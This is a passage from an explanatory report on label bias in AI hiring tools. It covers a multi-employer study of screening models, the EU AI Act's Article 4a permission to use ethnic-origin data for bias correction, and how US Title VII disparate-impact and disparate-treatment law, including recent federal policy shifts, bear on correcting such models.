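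These results don't show that the models repeated biased labels. The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted job performance. The disparities could come from which employees the clients picked, how well the games measured different groups, the small number of examples, or real differences relevant to the job. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary, says such tools "increase racial bias", but the study can't establish an increase because it did not measure what the employers' recruiters would have done without the models.

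It does show that a correction made during development can fail in use. The vendor aimed to remove adverse impact from every model before releasing it, and an earlier vendor-funded outside study had confirmed that it had done so for seven models. One possible explanation is that the applicants for a position differed from the people on whom the vendor had tested the model.

Applying elsewhere did not always get people a fresh assessment either. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none. If each application had independently carried the average 41.8 percent chance of rejection, only about one applicant in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. Some of these applicants may have been weaker, but the company also reused their game results for up to 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer.

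Human review would often have come too late, because a position received 2,404 applications on average and the researchers think employers rarely looked at applicants the models did not recommend. Finding these patterns required one vendor's data across many employers and the applicants' race, which about 60 percent of applicants had not reported.

### Permission to use group data in the European Union

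Developers need to know people's group membership to apply many repairs for biased labels, and to check whether any repair has worked. European data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, widened that exception when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

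Before the change, the exception covered only providers, the organizations that develop AI systems, and only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Hiring software is generally in that class. The new Article 4a also covers deployers, the organizations that use these systems, as well as providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They may use special-category data only where strictly necessary, and only if they meet all of these conditions:

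- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job effectively.
- The organization limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymization.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
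- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

Amsterdam's correction did not last, and the deletion rule could make it harder to check whether others do, because an organization that had deleted its data would have to collect more before testing again. The ban on sharing is likely to limit outside researchers as well. They might have to design tests for the organization to run itself, as the reporters in Amsterdam did.

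Article 4a already applies, and the amended Act backdates it to 2 February 2025 so that developers can prepare for their later duties. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring software and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, the dates Mondaq reported during the negotiations. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

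Providers of high-risk systems will then have to look for, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a gives everyone else permission but doesn't impose a duty. Ceccon and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't define how to detect or correct bias. In their experiments, a shortage of data about a group, which legislation emphasizes, did less harm than label bias combined with features that reveal group membership. A developer could therefore assemble a representative dataset, with everyone's ethnic origin recorded, and still not know whether the labels were right.

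### American law and the two worlds

The main federal law against employment discrimination in the United States is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It forbids disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also forbids some practices with a disparate impact, meaning that they look neutral but fall harder on one group. Congress wrote the test for disparate impact into the statute in 1991. It has three steps:

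1. The person suing shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The employer in the two-worlds example invited 50 percent of group a and 30 percent of group b, a ratio of 0.6, so it fails the four-fifths test in both worlds. In World 2, the employer could answer at the second step by showing that the job requires a driving license. The procedure therefore gives both sides a reason to bring in facts that the hiring records lack.

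When those facts are missing, the outcome depends on which side must prove its case. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel dated 9 June 2026, instead presumes that selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related. It would hold an employer liable only for practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

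The guidelines thus start closer to World 1 and the opinion closer to World 2. The records don't show which starting point is right, so a legislature, a court or an agency has to choose one. Validation doesn't remove the problem either, because an employer that validates a model against supervisors' ratings may only be showing that the model predicts a second set of biased labels.

### When the correction is itself discrimination

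Correcting for a disparate impact can expose an employer to a claim of disparate treatment. New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better than others, and the Supreme Court held in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was disparate treatment. The city had feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the gap in results alone did not give it a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would lose one.

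Several repairs for biased labels treat people differently by group, and a lower cut-off for group b is probably the most open to legal challenge. Since 1991, Title VII has barred employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex on employment-related tests, though it is less clear whether every screening model counts as a test. Reweighting and relabelling use group membership in training, but the finished model can apply one rule to everyone. The *Ricci* majority said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it fairly for people of all races. A repair made during training seems closer to designing a test than to discarding its results, but a court might not accept that analogy.

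The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that even race-neutral steps count as intentional discrimination if the employer's aim is to change the racial balance. On that view, the reason for a repair matters as much as the method. Suppose an employer replaces managers' ratings with a work-sample test, and more applicants from group b get through. The employer has an ordinary business reason if it made the change because the test better measures ability to do the job, but the Office would treat the same change as discrimination against group a if the employer made it to raise group b's share.

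The opinion is the executive branch's legal position. The employment law firm Ogletree points out that it is not a statute or a court ruling and doesn't change Title VII. It fits a wider change in federal policy. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) quotes Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, whose aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive to Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, then told its staff to close most pending disparate-impact investigations by 30 September 2025.

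Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* describes the agency's plan of 4 June 2026, which gives priority to intentional discrimination and names diversity programs with race- or sex-based quotas as targets. In July the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, and its agenda also listed the Uniform Guidelines for withdrawal. Outside employment, the Justice Department has dropped disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal funds, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program expects other agencies to follow.

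Ogletree notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact rules, and HR Law Watch's *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny* (2026) adds that state and local laws remain in place. Seyfarth Shaw sees an opportunity for private lawsuits over hiring software. An employer could therefore be sued over the effects of an uncorrected model, and people disadvantaged by a correction could sue too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard to bring a disparate-treatment claim.

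The employer in the two-worlds example would have better grounds for changing its labels if a second panel reassessed a sample of past applicants from both groups more thoroughly, without knowing which group each came from. The employer could then replace labels based on what the panel learned about each applicant, instead of adjusting them by group.
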